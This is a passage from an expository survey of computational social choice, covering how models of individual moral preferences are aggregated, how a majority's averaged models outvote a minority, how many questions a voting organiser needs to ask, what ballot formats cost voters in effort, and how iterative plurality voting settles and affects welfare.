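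In a 2025 study, Keswani and colleagues repeated the exercise with 404 people over three to five sessions and found that 6% to 20% of answers changed, with more changes where the trade-offs were harder. Only these 404 of the 1,410 participants gave valid answers in at least three sessions, so the figures describe the more persistent ones. Boerstler and colleagues cite an earlier study of trolley-style dilemmas in which 8% to 20% of participants switched sides. The ranges are similar, but people with a real stake might change their answers more or less often than these paid volunteers.

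People's inconsistency limits how accurately any model can predict their votes. If 14% of a person's answers depart from their usual choice, even a model that always predicts the usual choice will get 14% wrong.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions. Two models of the same person agreed in 80% of cases, and models of two different people agreed in 73%. These figures may make people look less consistent than they are, because much of the disagreement comes from fitting each model to just 60 answers. Even models of an imaginary respondent who never deviated from a fixed rule agreed with one another only 89% of the time.

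Random wavering partly cancels out in a large group, but it still matters when the vote is close, as in one contested case where the answers split 53% to 47%.

Some changes aren't random, though. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews in which four participants changed their minds about what was relevant while explaining their choices. One started to count a patient's future working hours as a sign of quality of life, "even though I said that shouldn't matter". A model fitted to the earlier answers would keep voting according to a view the person had given up.

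For the least stable participants in the 2025 study, the models' errors grew over later sessions in three of four tests. Keswani and colleagues couldn't tell from the choices alone whether these participants had thought harder or got tired. If they had thought harder, the system should use their latest answers, but if they were tired, the earlier ones may be better. The researchers suggest asking people for their reasons as well as their choices.

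### When a majority's models outvote a minority's

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, argue that averaging gives minorities less than their share. They imagine a majority and a minority, each with identical preferences among its members, and represent each group's weights as an arrow of length 1. The wider the angle φ between the arrows, the more often the groups disagree. If the minority makes up a share α of the population, the averaged arrow lies at an angle ψ from the majority's, where

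$$\tan\psi=\frac{\alpha\sin\varphi}{1-\alpha+\alpha\cos\varphi}$$

and the minority gets its way in a fraction ψ/φ of disputes. A 30% minority that disagrees with the majority about half of all cases (φ = 90°) wins 26% of the disputes. If the groups disagree about five cases in six (φ = 150°), it wins only 12.5%, so its influence is weakest when it has most to object to. The results are worse still if the groups exaggerate. A majority can always overstate its position enough to cancel the minority's pull, and in any stable outcome it wins every dispute.

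Feffer and colleagues argue that the variation within real groups wouldn't remove the problem. Letting the models vote separately, as WeBuildAI does, wouldn't remove it either. With two options, the Borda count is a majority vote, so if every model votes and all votes count equally, the 30% minority loses every time. Taking the median of each weight also gives the majority every dispute. Averaging is less harsh on the minority when everyone answers honestly.

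Following one participant chosen at random is strategyproof, and the minority would win 30% of disputes on average. The usual objection is that this leaves too much to chance. A system that makes many decisions could draw a new person for each, so the effects of chance would even out, but each decision would still depend on one person's model. In the food trial, one volunteer's model predicted only 56% of new answers.

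Other rules aim for proportionality without relying on a single person. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* tests voting rules meant to give groups their fair share over a series of decisions. The voters in its test are models of each country's Moral Machine answers, and they vote in 100 rounds. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, propose a veto that grows with a group's size. Under their basic rule, if all members of a 30% minority rank the same two of ten options last and find both unacceptable, the minority can block those two whatever everyone else wants. If there are only two options, the minority can't block either, so the rule wouldn't help in the disputes that Feffer and colleagues describe. The rule would also require models of what people can accept, not just of what they prefer.

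### Time saved and objections lost

Participants in WeBuildAI spent four or five sessions of roughly an hour each working on their models and reviewing the results. Voting in person on all 1,760 donations, at a minute each, would have taken each participant 29 hours, and staff who handle 100 donations on a busy day couldn't have waited for the votes. When a car's brakes have failed, there is no time for a live vote at all.

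Participants give up the chance to object to a particular decision. A person voting directly can consider anything they know about the case, but a model uses only factors chosen in advance. One employee of 412 Food Rescue gave the example of a recipient who loves peaches and bakes them into pies. WeBuildAI therefore shows a dispatcher the twelve highest-ranked recipients and lets the dispatcher make the final choice, an arrangement that nearly all participants welcomed.

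But the dispatcher works for the organisation, and the other participants have no say at that point. One volunteer cared most about poverty and access to food, and learned from the averaged models that the staff gave these factors little weight. The volunteer still thought the algorithm was fair but trusted the organisation less.

Comparisons also give people no way to reject both options. From 27 interviews with parents and people who help them apply for school places, Robertson found that the way a system asks for preferences defines how people can take part. *What if I Don’t Like any of the Choices?* also uses school assignment as its case. It argues that methods based on individual preferences may hold back social justice, and calls for more expressive kinds of participation. Someone who dislikes how their model votes can retrain it. Thirteen WeBuildAI participants did so by answering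 another 50 to 100 questions, but a retrained model votes only on later donations.

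## How many questions does a good group decision need?

An organiser who asks people directly, rather than consulting models of them, can often stop before they have stated all their preferences. If 51 of 100 voters name the same favourite, the organiser needn't ask the other 49, because their votes can't change a plurality result. In other cases, asking for slightly more than a ranking, such as how much a person cares, may help the group choose better. The benefit of either approach depends on which questions the organiser picks and how much work each one takes to answer.

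### When the answers settle the result

An alternative is a possible winner if at least one way of filling in the missing preferences makes it win, and a necessary winner if every way does. Endriss (2010) notes in *Information and Communication in Voting* that questioning can stop once every possible winner is also a necessary winner.

Suppose the chair has asked the nine voters only for their first choices. This is enough under plurality, where A wins on the tie-break. Under the Borda count, each alternative has 6 points from its three first places and could get between 0 and 6 more from the other six ballots, so all three are possible winners and none is a necessary winner.

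Finding the possible winners can be hard even for a computer. In *On the Exact Amount of Missing Information that makes Finding Possible Winners Hard*, Dey and Misra (2016) show that for many common voting rules the problem is NP-complete even if each ballot leaves only one or two pairs of alternatives undecided. No known method is therefore fast on every large case. The difficulty comes from the number of alternatives, so a committee choosing among three candidates can ignore it.

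Communication complexity is the number of bits, or yes-or-no answers, that voters must supply in the worst case, even when the organiser chooses the best possible questions. Identifying a person's favourite among 20 alternatives takes up to 5 bits, and identifying their full ranking takes up to 62. *Communication Complexity of Common Voting Rules* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2004) ranks eleven rules by this measure. Plurality requires the least communication, and the Borda count requires the third most. With n voters and m alternatives, the number of bits Borda requires grows in proportion to n × m × log m, as does the number needed to send every complete ranking, so good questions can reduce communication by at most a fixed fraction on the hardest profiles.

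### Minimax regret

Most profiles may be much easier than the hardest ones, but an organiser still has to decide whom to ask next and what to choose if time runs out. Lu and Boutilier (2011), in *Robust Approximation and Incremental Elicitation in Voting Protocols*, use minimax regret for both decisions. They calculate how far each alternative's score could fall short of the winner's, given what is still unknown, and provisionally choose the alternative whose largest possible shortfall is smallest.

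To find the worst shortfall of alternative a, the organiser compares it with each rival w and fills in every ballot as unfavourably to a as the answers allow. If a ballot doesn't yet show which of the two is higher, w goes above a, with as many other alternatives as possible between them. If the voter is known to prefer a, the two go as close together as possible. In symbols, the maximum regret of a is

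$$\text{MR}(a)=\max_{w}\;\sum_{i}\;\max_{v_i}\,\big[s(w,v_i)-s(a,v_i)\big]$$

where v_i stands for any complete ranking that fits voter i's answers so far, and s(a, v_i) is the number of points a gets from it. Borda points simply add up, so each ballot can be treated separately, and the computing time grows only with n × m³.

The table follows the nine voters as the chair collects more answers.

| Answers collected | Maximum regret of A | of B | of C |
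|---|---|---|---|
| All nine first choices (9 answers) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Also the second choices of voters 1 to 3 (12) | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Also the second choices of voters 4 and 5 (14) | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The 6 for C in the first row comes from comparing C with A in the worst case. Voters 1 to 3 put C last, which gives A a 2-point lead on each ballot. Voters 4 to 6 put A second and C last, which adds 1 point each. Voters 7 to 9 put C first and A second, which subtracts 1 point each. A's total lead is 6 + 3 − 3 = 6 points.

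When voters 1 to 3 turn out to rank C second, A's lead over C on each of their ballots falls from 2 points to 1, so C's regret drops to 3. The second choices of voters 4 and 5 then rule out A, and B cannot win either. These 14 answers give the same winner as full rankings, which would have taken 18 answers, two per voter. No smaller set of first and second choices could have determined the winner.

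However, the chair can tell only in hindsight which voters to ask. After the first round, all three alternatives have the same regret, so the chair has no reason to start with voters 1 to 3. If the chair had started with voters 7 to 9, B would have had the smallest regret, also 3, and proving that C wins would have taken at least 16 answers in all. After 12 well-chosen answers, the chair can see that voters 4 to 6 matter but still can't tell that voter 6's second choice will be useless.

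A maximum regret of zero guarantees only that no alternative scores higher. If the chair had never contacted voter 6, C's regret would have reached zero after 13 answers, but A could still have tied with C at 11 points and won the alphabetical tie-break.

In *Preference elicitation and robust winner determination for single- and multi-winner social choice*, Lu and Boutilier (2019) choose questions with what they call the current solution strategy, which uses the latest regret calculation to pick a question likely to reduce the regret quickly. In simulations and on real data, this strategy often found the best alternative after voters had revealed a fairly small part of their preferences. One set of simulations used 100 voters and 20 alternatives, and varied how far the voters' rankings scattered around a shared order. Groups that need a quick decision can also stop early and accept a small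 regret.

The safest choice may be one that cannot win. Lu and Boutilier give an example, shown here with five voters, for a rule under which every voter approves two alternatives. Voter 1 approves X and Y, and voter 2 approves Y and Z. The other three haven't finished answering, but each will approve X or Z, perhaps both, and none will approve Y. Y therefore ends with exactly 2 approvals, while either X or Z must get at least 3. Y still has the smallest maximum regret, because it can fall at most 2 approvals short of the winner, whereas X or Z might end with 1 approval against the other's 4. A group that has to decide now might reasonably prefer Y, but one that insists on following its voting rule has to keep asking questions.

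### Counting questions against hindsight

Shah and Yu (2026), in *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions*, measure how much the lack of hindsight costs. Their organiser can ask any voter for a favourite, then for the next favourite, and so on down the ranking. The competitive ratio is

$$\sup\;\frac{\text{number of answers the organiser collects}}{\text{fewest answers that would have settled the result}}$$

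taken over all preference profiles. Communication complexity treats a profile that needs many answers as a failure, but this ratio compares the organiser's performance on each profile with the best possible on that same profile.

For plurality, the best achievable ratio of answers collected to answers needed is 2. Asking all n voters for their favourite takes n answers, but if just over half name the same candidate, their answers alone would have been enough. No method can be sure of avoiding the extra questions, because the organiser may happen to question all the other voters before the last few in the majority.

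Every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner has a ratio that grows in proportion to m. Shah and Yu's proof uses profiles like the following one, with 100 voters and two leading alternatives, V and W. Forty-nine voters rank W first and V second. Another 47 rank both in the last two places, and only two of these 47 put W above V. The remaining four voters prefer V, so W beats V by 51 to 49. The two ballots that favour W look like the other 45 until the last two places. An organiser who knew in advance which two they were could read just those two to the end, but without that knowledge the organiser may have to read nearly all 47 to the end.

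Many of these questions are needed because people have to rank from the top. If the organiser could ask "V or W?" directly, each of the 47 voters would need to answer one question. The organiser can find the Condorcet winner, if there is one, by using such questions to run a knockout tournament and then comparing the survivor with the alternatives it hasn't met. However many alternatives there are, this takes fewer than four times as many answers as an organiser with hindsight would need. This helps explain why Conitzer and Sandholm, who don't restrict how voters send their information, showed that identifying a Condorcet winner takes less communication than the Borda count.

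For the Borda count, the best ratio is between 3 and the order of √m. GPT-5.6-Sol, a language model from OpenAI, derived the upper bound, improving on the m^(2/3) in an earlier version of the paper. With its constant included, the upper bound is 20√m, which improves on collecting complete rankings only when there are more than about 400 alternatives. That is far too many for a committee, but Shah and Yu have in mind platforms such as Polis, where people vote on thousands of statements.

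The method behind the √m bound tests alternatives against a series of score thresholds. Shah and Yu's other method, pruning, is simpler and has the weaker guarantee of order m^(2/3). It proceeds in rounds:

- Everyone still in the process names their next favourite.
- The organiser works out the lowest and highest total each alternative could end with, and drops any whose highest is below another's lowest.
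- Voters who have already placed all the surviving alternatives get no more questions.

In a vote with 101 voters and 20 alternatives, suppose fifty voters rank A first and B second, another fifty rank B first and A second, and the last voter puts A second from bottom and B at the bottom. After two rounds, only A and B can win, and 100 voters have already placed both. Only the last voter gets further questions, so the total is 219 answers, compared with 1,919 if everyone were asked to continue. Pruning doesn't help in the nine-voter example, where, after the first round, every alternative could still end with anything from 6 to 12 points, so all 18 answers are needed.

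Shah and Yu also tested pruning on at least 7,000 profiles per rule from PrefLib, a collection of real rankings. The median ratio was usually close to 2 and didn't clearly rise with the number of alternatives. It was about as low for the rules that always elect a Condorcet winner, despite their bad worst case. In real profiles, the decisive answer evidently isn't often at the bottom of a few ballots.

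For those Condorcet rules, the shortest proof that an alternative wins often leaves out many of the voters who dislike it. A few answers from its supporters show that it beats nearly everything, and its opponents' answers add nothing to the proof. But if the process stops early, choosing whom to ask gives the organiser some power over the outcome.

A static form can also spare voters most of the work of a full ranking if enough people fill it in. In *Comparing Election Methods Where Each Voter Ranks Only Few Candidates*, Bentert and Skowron (2019) ask each voter which of two random alternatives is better. As in RLHF, an alternative's average win rate estimates its Borda score. In their simulations, a couple of hundred voters were usually enough for a reasonably good approximation. Having each voter rank a few random alternatives mostly worked better than having them rank their top few, except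 when preferences had little or no structure.

With thousands of voters, asking each one to make a single random comparison may achieve most of what adaptive elicitation offers, and nobody has to wait for anyone else's answer. Nine voters are too few for this method, and a random sample can't settle a very close contest.

### Asking how much people care

Even the nine voters' complete rankings can hide a large difference in welfare. In the extreme case described earlier, A is worth 4.5 times as much to the group as C, the Borda winner.

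One extra question per person would reveal this. In *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain*, Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2019) assume that the organiser already has everyone's ranking and can also ask a person how much one alternative is worth to them, which is called a value query. In their simplest method, the organiser asks each person the value of their favourite and elects the alternative with the highest total. In the extreme case, voters 1 to 5 would say 1, voter 6 would say 1/2, and voters 7 to 9 would say about 1/3. The totals are 3 for A, 2.5 for B and about 1 for C, so A wins.

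If each person answers λ questions about their top λ alternatives, this method guarantees a distortion of at most 1 + (m − 1)/λ. For three alternatives (m = 3), the bound is 3 with one question per person and 2 with two. Choosing the questions more carefully gives better guarantees when there are many alternatives. The table gives the guarantees for rules that don't use chance, leaving out constant factors.

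| Value queries per person | Distortion |
|---|---|
| None | m² |
| 1 | m |
| log m | √m |
| 2 log m | ∛m |
| log² m | a constant |

The last three rows use binary search. Suppose a person has ranked 64 alternatives and values the favourite at 0.30. The organiser wants to find the lowest-ranked alternative worth at least half as much. They first ask about one near the middle. If its value is below 0.15, they next ask about one near the middle of the upper half, and so on. Six questions find the cut-off, say the fourth alternative, with a value of 0.16. The organiser then treats the second and third as worth 0.16 too. This understates their value by at most about half, and a further search with a lower cut-off can cover the alternatives below the fourth.

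With m alternatives, the method needs on the order of log² m questions per person to achieve constant distortion. That is about 100 questions for 1,000 alternatives, but about 19 for 20 alternatives, almost as many as asking about every alternative. In *Beyond the worst case* (2023), Caragiannis and Fehrs later proved that no deterministic method can guarantee constant distortion with fewer than order log m questions per person. They also showed that with a single question per person, distortion must grow at least as fast as √m, even if everybody values each alternative at either 0 or 1.

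Amanatidis and colleagues conjectured that a fixed number of questions, regardless of m, would be enough to achieve √m distortion. For two questions, they proved only that the distortion must grow at least as fast as m^(1/6), which grows much more slowly than √m.

Asking each person one question can help far more on average than in the worst case. Caragiannis and Fehrs study people whose values are independent random draws from one known distribution. If each value is 0 or 1, one question per person keeps the average distortion below a constant. Without questions, every rule based on rankings can have an average distortion of order m, hardly better than choosing at random. This happens when almost nobody cares about any of the options, because the rankings don't reveal the rare person who does. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, even a random choice has an average distortion of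 at most 2. Independent draws leave out the tastes people share and their influence on one another.

Value queries need answers on a common scale. If one person's 0.3 means more than another's 0.6, adding them up makes no sense, and anyone who exaggerates gets extra influence. But Amanatidis and colleagues show that their guarantees still hold, with worse constants, if every answer is within a fixed factor of the truth. They also show that on the order of log² m questions such as "Is this at least twice as good as that?" can replace the numerical answers and still achieve constant distortion, assuming each person's values add up to the same total.

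A threshold question asks a person to tick every alternative worth at least a given amount to them. Latifian and Voudouris (2024), in *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Matching*, credit Ebadian and colleagues with showing that one well-chosen threshold gives a distortion of order √m in voting. In the table, a value-query method needs log m questions to match that, though ticking a long list isn't the same amount of work as answering one value query.

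Latifian and Voudouris study matching problems, where each of n people receives one of n items. If the rule doesn't use chance, rankings alone give a distortion of order n². One threshold reduces this to n, two to √n and three to ∛n. Conference organisers already use something similar when they ask reviewers which papers they are eager, willing or unwilling to review. The thresholds are the same for everyone and fixed in advance, so this is static aggregation with more informative input.

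Choosing questions at random can further reduce the information needed. Anshelevich and colleagues summarise results by Mandal, Shah and Woodruff for voting that starts without any rankings. To reach a distortion of d with m alternatives, each person must supply about m/d bits if the organiser fixes the questions, but only about m/d³ if the organiser can choose them at random, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 1,000 alternatives and a target distortion of 5, each person would supply roughly 200 bits with fixed questions and 8 with random ones.

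### What a question costs the person answering

In all these results, each answer counts as one unit of effort, whether it names a favourite or assigns a number to the thirty-second of 64 alternatives. Most measurements of the real effort come from participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how a city should spend part of its budget.

*Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting* (2020) reports times from a 2015 Boston vote with ten projects on the ballot. The median voter took 61 seconds to approve four projects and 70 seconds to fill in a knapsack ballot, which means choosing projects that fit within the budget. Four comparisons, in which voters picked which of two projects gave better value for money, took 14 seconds. The knapsack ballot came after the approval ballot, so voters already knew the projects. But a 2016 vote that put the knapsack ballot first supported the paper's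 conclusion that it isn't much slower than the approval ballot.

Each comparison took only 3.5 seconds, but sorting ten projects completely takes at least 22 comparisons in the worst case. At the same pace, that is 77 seconds, longer than either ballot took. An elicitation method that replaces one approval ballot with 22 comparisons therefore saves no time, even if each question is easy.

Judging value for money also becomes much harder when people must do it for a whole list. Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (2023), in *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*, assigned participants to one of six ballot formats. Those who ranked projects by value for money were the slowest in the tutorial, the follow-up quiz and the vote. Those who distributed points or ticked every project above a threshold were the next slowest to vote. These are also the formats that give an organiser some information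 about how much people care, so part of their theoretical advantage depends on voters doing more work.

The differences between the other formats were modest. According to *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (2023), which describes the same experiment with 1,800 participants, all formats except the value-for-money ranking took similar amounts of time. Approving up to five projects did slightly better than the rest on every measure, including how easy people found it. An earlier experiment, in which 1,200 people chose items to have on a desert island, also found that approving a fixed number imposed little burden. But *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023) points out that those participants didn't always perceive it that way. People who feel overworked may not come back for another round, even if the format is quick.

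Some tasks are too demanding for most people even when they involve only one question. In *What Should We Optimize in Participatory Budgeting?*, Rosenfeld and Talmon (2021) first asked participants to choose the best combination of five projects within a budget, given each project's cost and its benefit to five shops. Although this was only one question per budget, most participants found it too time-consuming and technical to complete properly. The researchers then offered five ready-made combinations, which made the task manageable but prevented participants from proposing their own. Bentert and Skowron mention a common belief that people can rank at most five to nine alternatives, which would also rule out complete rankings of longer lists.

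Easy questions don't guarantee careful answers either. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (Amster, Akirav et al., 2025) used pairwise comparisons to keep the burden on participants as low as possible. Participants gave their ideal budget and then repeatedly chose between two others. Across 82 polls, only 1,778 of 3,408 sets of responses passed the attention checks. The researchers dropped the other 48%, so the polls needed almost two participants for each usable set of responses. Careless answers are especially harmful in adaptive elicitation. An early one can lead to the wrong later questions, and a method that stops as soon as the winner seems certain never collects the answers that might reveal the mistake.

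The format can also change what people choose. *Rank, Pack, or Approve* (2024) compares ballots from eight elections in which the same voters gave both a ranking and a knapsack ballot. A voter's ranking predicted their knapsack ballot well, especially if the prediction skipped projects that no longer fit the budget and took the next affordable one, but the two ballots weren't identical. An organiser who switches to an easier format gets roughly the same information, but the change might affect the result of a close vote.

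A count of answers also leaves out how much each one reveals. Suppose two populations are choosing among A, B and C. In the first, all six possible rankings are equally common. In the second, half the people rank A≻B≻C and half rank C≻B≻A. Every pairwise comparison splits both populations evenly, so if each person compares only one pair, no number of answers can distinguish them. Asking each person for their favourite of the three does distinguish them, because nobody in the second population names B. Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements*, use this example to argue that measuring how divided a group is often takes questions about three or more alternatives. The organiser can then recruit more people and ask less of each, or recruit fewer and ask more.

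The total number of answers also doesn't show how evenly the questions are shared among voters. In the example with 101 voters, pruning saves 1,700 answers, but one voter gives 19 while everyone else gives two. That person also has to stay available through 19 rounds. Organisers can't assume that people will return, since most participants in the repeated kidney study by Keswani and colleagues didn't give valid answers in three sessions. Asking in larger batches reduces the waiting but collects some unnecessary answers. In the example with nine voters, reaching C takes at least 14 answers over three rounds of contact, while a form that asks for first and second choices together collects 18 in one sitting.

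## What happens when people can see the result and vote again?

In adaptive elicitation, people keep answering new questions, but every earlier answer is final. In iterative voting, people can change their ballots after seeing the result, and voting ends when nobody wants to make another change. *Acyclic Games and Iterative Voting* (Meir, Polukarov and colleagues, 2016) extends a 2010 conference paper that started the formal study of iterative voting.

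In this model, people's rankings stay the same and only their ballots change. A best response is the ballot change that gets a voter the best winner they can, assuming all other ballots stay the same. Voters look only one step ahead, so they change their ballots only if that would immediately produce a winner they like better. The process ends at a Nash equilibrium, a set of ballots where no voter can get a winner they like better by changing only their own ballot.

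The nine voters start with honest plurality ballots, and A wins the three-way tie. Suppose voter 4 is the first to reconsider.

| Change | Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes for C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest ballots | 3 | 3 | 3 | A |
| Voter 4 moves from B to C | 3 | 2 | 4 | C |
| Voter 6 moves from B to A | 4 | 1 | 4 | A |
| Voter 5 moves from B to C | 4 | 0 | 5 | C |

Voter 4 likes B best but can't make B win alone, so voter 4 switches to C, which they prefer to A. Voter 6 ranks C last and makes A win again on the tie-break. Voter 5 then gives C a fifth vote, and after that no voter can get a result they prefer by changing only their own vote.

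If voter 7 moves first, from C to B, the tally becomes 3 for A, 4 for B and 2 for C, and the process ends with B as the winner. Voters 1 to 3 rank B last and would all prefer C, but none of them can change the winner alone. All three would have to switch to C together, and C would then win 5 to 4.

A, the original winner, always loses in the end. The first voter to switch takes a vote from B or C, and that alternative can no longer win. The contest is then in effect a head-to-head vote between A and the other alternative, which C would win by 5 to 4 and B by 6 to 3. Whether B or C wins therefore depends on who moves first. Five voters can gain by moving first. If voter 4 or 5 does so, C wins, and if voter 7, 8 or 9 does, B wins. If the chair picked the first mover at random from these five, B would win three times in five, although C beats B head to head.

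Looking only one step ahead can also be a mistake. If voter 7 moves first, B wins, but if voter 4 moves first, the winner is C, voter 7's favourite. Voter 4 prefers B to C, so each side would do better to let the other compromise. A real committee might spend a long time waiting for somebody to give in, which the model leaves out.

### When the changes stop

Meir and colleagues prove that the process always ends under plurality if it meets four conditions:

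- All votes count equally.
- People change their ballots one at a time.
- Ties follow a fixed order.
- Each change is a "direct reply", which means that the voter moves to the alternative that wins as a result.

Under these conditions, it doesn't matter who moves when or which ballots people start with. If they start with honest ballots, n voters choosing among m alternatives can make at most n × m changes. The limit for the nine voters is 27, but they need only one or three. There is a limit because each change takes a vote from a losing alternative and gives it to a new winner. The winning score never falls, so an alternative that someone has abandoned can't catch up, and each voter has only m alternatives to abandon.

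The result fails without the condition about direct replies. In one example, there are two voters and a third ballot that always goes to A. Voter 1 ranks A≻B≻C and voter 2 ranks C≻B≻A. At the start, voter 1 votes for B and voter 2 for C, so there is a three-way tie, which A wins. Voter 2 switches to B, and B wins. Voter 1 switches to C to bring A back, which creates another three-way tie. Voter 2 switches to C, and C wins. Voter 1 then switches to B, which restores the starting votes, and the cycle can repeat forever. Voter 1 could end it by voting for A, as people who want A presumably would.

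Unequal vote weights are a more serious problem because three voters with weights 1, 2 and 3 can cycle even if they start from honest ballots and make only direct replies. The process always ends if there are only two weighted voters and everyone else's ballot is fixed. Random tie-breaking also removes the guarantee that the process ends, although some sequence of changes still leads from any set of ballots to an equilibrium.

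Few other voting rules settle as reliably as plurality, according to Kavner and Xia's summary of the results. The process also ends under veto, where each voter names one alternative to reject and the one with the fewest rejections wins. No other rule that gives points for positions on the ballot is certain to settle, and neither is Copeland's rule, which counts head-to-head victories. For the nine voters, both the Borda count and Copeland's rule elect C from a single round of honest ballots, but neither is sure to settle if people can keep revising. A group that wants to allow revision may have to use plurality, even though it initially gave these voters a worse winner.

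### When everybody moves at once

People who read the same opinion poll may change their votes at the same time rather than in turn. If the five of the nine voters who could gain by switching all do so at once, voters 4 and 5 switch to C and voters 7 to 9 switch to B. The tally is then 3 for A, 4 for B and 2 for C. B wins, but three of its four votes come from people who prefer C, and both of C's votes come from people who prefer B. This odd result is stable because nobody can gain by changing their vote alone.

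The basic model also has trouble with large electorates, where one ballot almost never changes the winner. Suppose 100 voters have these rankings:

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | C | B |
| 35 | B | C | A |
| 20 | C | B | A |
| 5 | C | A | B |

A leads by five votes, so no single voter can change the result, and the process ends before anyone changes their vote. Real supporters of C would probably look at the poll and consider which of the two leaders they would find acceptable.

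Weigel, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Trembling toward Duverger*, model how voters revise their ballots after each poll. Every voter assumes that each of the other ballots has a tiny chance of changing, and chooses the ballot that matters most in the most likely close races. They prove that if everyone first votes honestly and both leaders are at least four votes ahead of all the others, then after one round of revision everyone votes for whichever leader they prefer and nobody wants to change again. With three candidates, a lead of two votes over the third is enough. If preferences are random, the chance that one round isn't enough shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of voters.

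In the example, 20 of C's 25 supporters switch to B and 5 switch to A, so B wins by 55 to 45. Revision has turned a plurality vote into a runoff between the two leaders. This corrects the first result, in which A beat B even though most people prefer B to A. But C would have beaten A by 60 to 40 and B by 65 to 35 in head-to-head votes, and it ends up with no votes because it came third in the first poll.

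The process can still fail to settle when the first poll is close. In one of the paper's examples, two of six voters rank A≻C≻B, two rank B≻C≻A, and the last two rank C first but disagree about A and B. Everyone values their second choice fairly highly. The first poll is a 2–2–2 tie. The supporters of A and B then move to C as a compromise, while C's own two supporters leave for their second choices, so C has four votes. C's supporters return in the next round, giving C all six. With C safe, the other four go back to their favourites and the tie reappears. Larger electorates can have longer cycles. In an example with 27 voters, the tally repeats every five rounds and the ballots repeat every ten.

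Repeated voting can settle even when voters don't know the exact tallies, as in the model of *Plurality Voting under Uncertainty* (2014). Voters in the model avoid a candidate if, as far as they can tell, voting for another might improve the outcome and couldn't make it worse. The process always reaches an equilibrium, regardless of the starting point, the degree of uncertainty, or the order in which voters or groups of voters move.

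### Is the new winner better?

If each place in a ranking is worth the same to every voter, revision can't make the result worse for the nine voters as a group. A, B and C each have three first places, but A has one second place, B has three and C has five. Whatever a second place is worth, neither B nor C can be worse than A.

This conclusion depends on the assumption about places. In the extreme case described earlier, where voters 1 to 3 care intensely about A and voters 7 to 9 hardly care who wins, A is worth 4.5 to the group, B about 3.5 and C about 1. Revision then lowers welfare whichever path it takes, because a nearly indifferent voter will still change their ballot for a tiny gain.

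Even when each place on the ballot is worth the same to every voter, revising votes can make the outcome much worse. Kavner and Xia start from an earlier result by Brânzei and colleagues, who showed that the final winner under plurality has at most one fewer first-place ranking than the original winner. That result doesn't account for rankings below first place. The following profile of 200 voters uses Kavner and Xia's construction.

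| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | A | C | B |
| 67 | B | A | C |
| 32 | C | A | B |
| 34 | C | B | A |

A and B tie with 67 votes each, and A wins on the tie-break. C has 66 and can't win, because one more vote would only put it in a tie that A wins. C's supporters therefore move to A or B one at a time, each move changing the winner, until the 32 who prefer A to B run out and B wins. B also beats A in a head-to-head vote, by 101 to 99. But B's supporters rank A second while A's supporters rank B last, so A has 233 Borda points and B has 168.

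The group has lost 65 points, about a third of a place per person. In general, if $u_2$ is the value of a second place and $u_m$ the value of a last place, the worst-case loss for n voters and m alternatives is at least

$$(u_2-u_m)\left(\frac{n}{m}-2\right)$$

so it grows in proportion to the number of voters. It can't grow any faster, because no group can lose more than it had.

The average case is more encouraging. Kavner and Xia prove that if every ranking is equally likely and people vote independently, revision raises total welfare on average, even if an adversary chooses the order of moves. The gain comes from elections in which two alternatives are tied or one vote apart. Without revision, a single vote or alphabetical tie-breaking decides between them. Revision lets everyone who prefers a third alternative switch to one of the two, so the one the majority prefers wins. This usually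 raises welfare, since under uniformly random rankings the majority's choice tends to rank higher on people's ballots. Close races among three or more alternatives can lower welfare, but they are too rare to cancel the gain.

The gain is small, however. With n voters, the chance of a two-way tie shrinks as 1/√n, and correcting the result of a tie is worth about √n to the whole group. The expected total gain therefore stays roughly constant as n grows, and the average gain per voter shrinks towards zero. In simulations by Kavner and Xia with four alternatives and between 100 and 1,000 voters, the average gain was also positive but close to zero, because in many of the random elections no voter had a reason to change their vote.

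Few people believe that real rankings are uniformly random, and the gain can disappear under other assumptions. *Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting* (Kavner and Xia, 2024) studies populations with three alternatives and only four of the six possible rankings. A≻B≻C and B≻C≻A are equally common, as are C≻A≻B and C≻B≻A, but the last two are rare enough that C trails A and B. For large, even numbers of voters, revising votes raises average welfare if the share with A≻B≻C is between a third and 40%, and lowers it if the share is between 40% and a half. If the number of voters is odd, revising votes always raises average welfare.

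One extra voter can turn the average effect of revision from a loss into a gain. In these populations, B is much the better of the two leaders, because A's supporters rank it second and B's supporters rank A last. In close races, revision sometimes replaces A with B, a large gain, and about equally often replaces B with A, a large loss. These gains and losses nearly cancel, so the average depends on small things such as how often an exact tie occurs and who wins it, which change with one more voter. If one alternative has a clear lead in first places, the average effect of revision becomes exponentially small as the electorate grows.

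Experiments haven't settled the question either. Kavner and Xia cite two sets of simulations that found gains in welfare, one with voters who could change their ballots only in limited ways and one with voters who estimated the tally from their neighbours in a social network. But in their 2024 paper, they describe other simulations and experiments with human subjects as inconclusive about welfare, and say that nobody yet knows how well the model describes real voters' behaviour. The theoretical effect is so small on average that a modest experiment could easily miss it.

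### A decision that never closes

Iterative voting ends with one winner, but a group that has to choose repeatedly, such as colleagues who pick a restaurant every week, doesn't need an end point. Brandl and Brandt designed their urn process for decisions like this. As described earlier, in most rounds a randomly chosen voter draws two balls, chooses one as the group's decision and relabels the other to match. With a small probability r, the mutation rate, one randomly drawn ball gets a random label instead. The number of balls stays fixed, and the starting mix can be anything.

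Let p(x) be the share of balls labelled x, and let M(x, y) again be x's majority margin over y, as a share of all voters. If the voter returns the first ball before drawing the second, which makes little difference in a large urn, the average change in the number of x balls per round is

$$2(1-r)\,p(x)\sum_y p(y)\,M(x,y)\;+\;r\left(\frac1m-p(x)\right)$$

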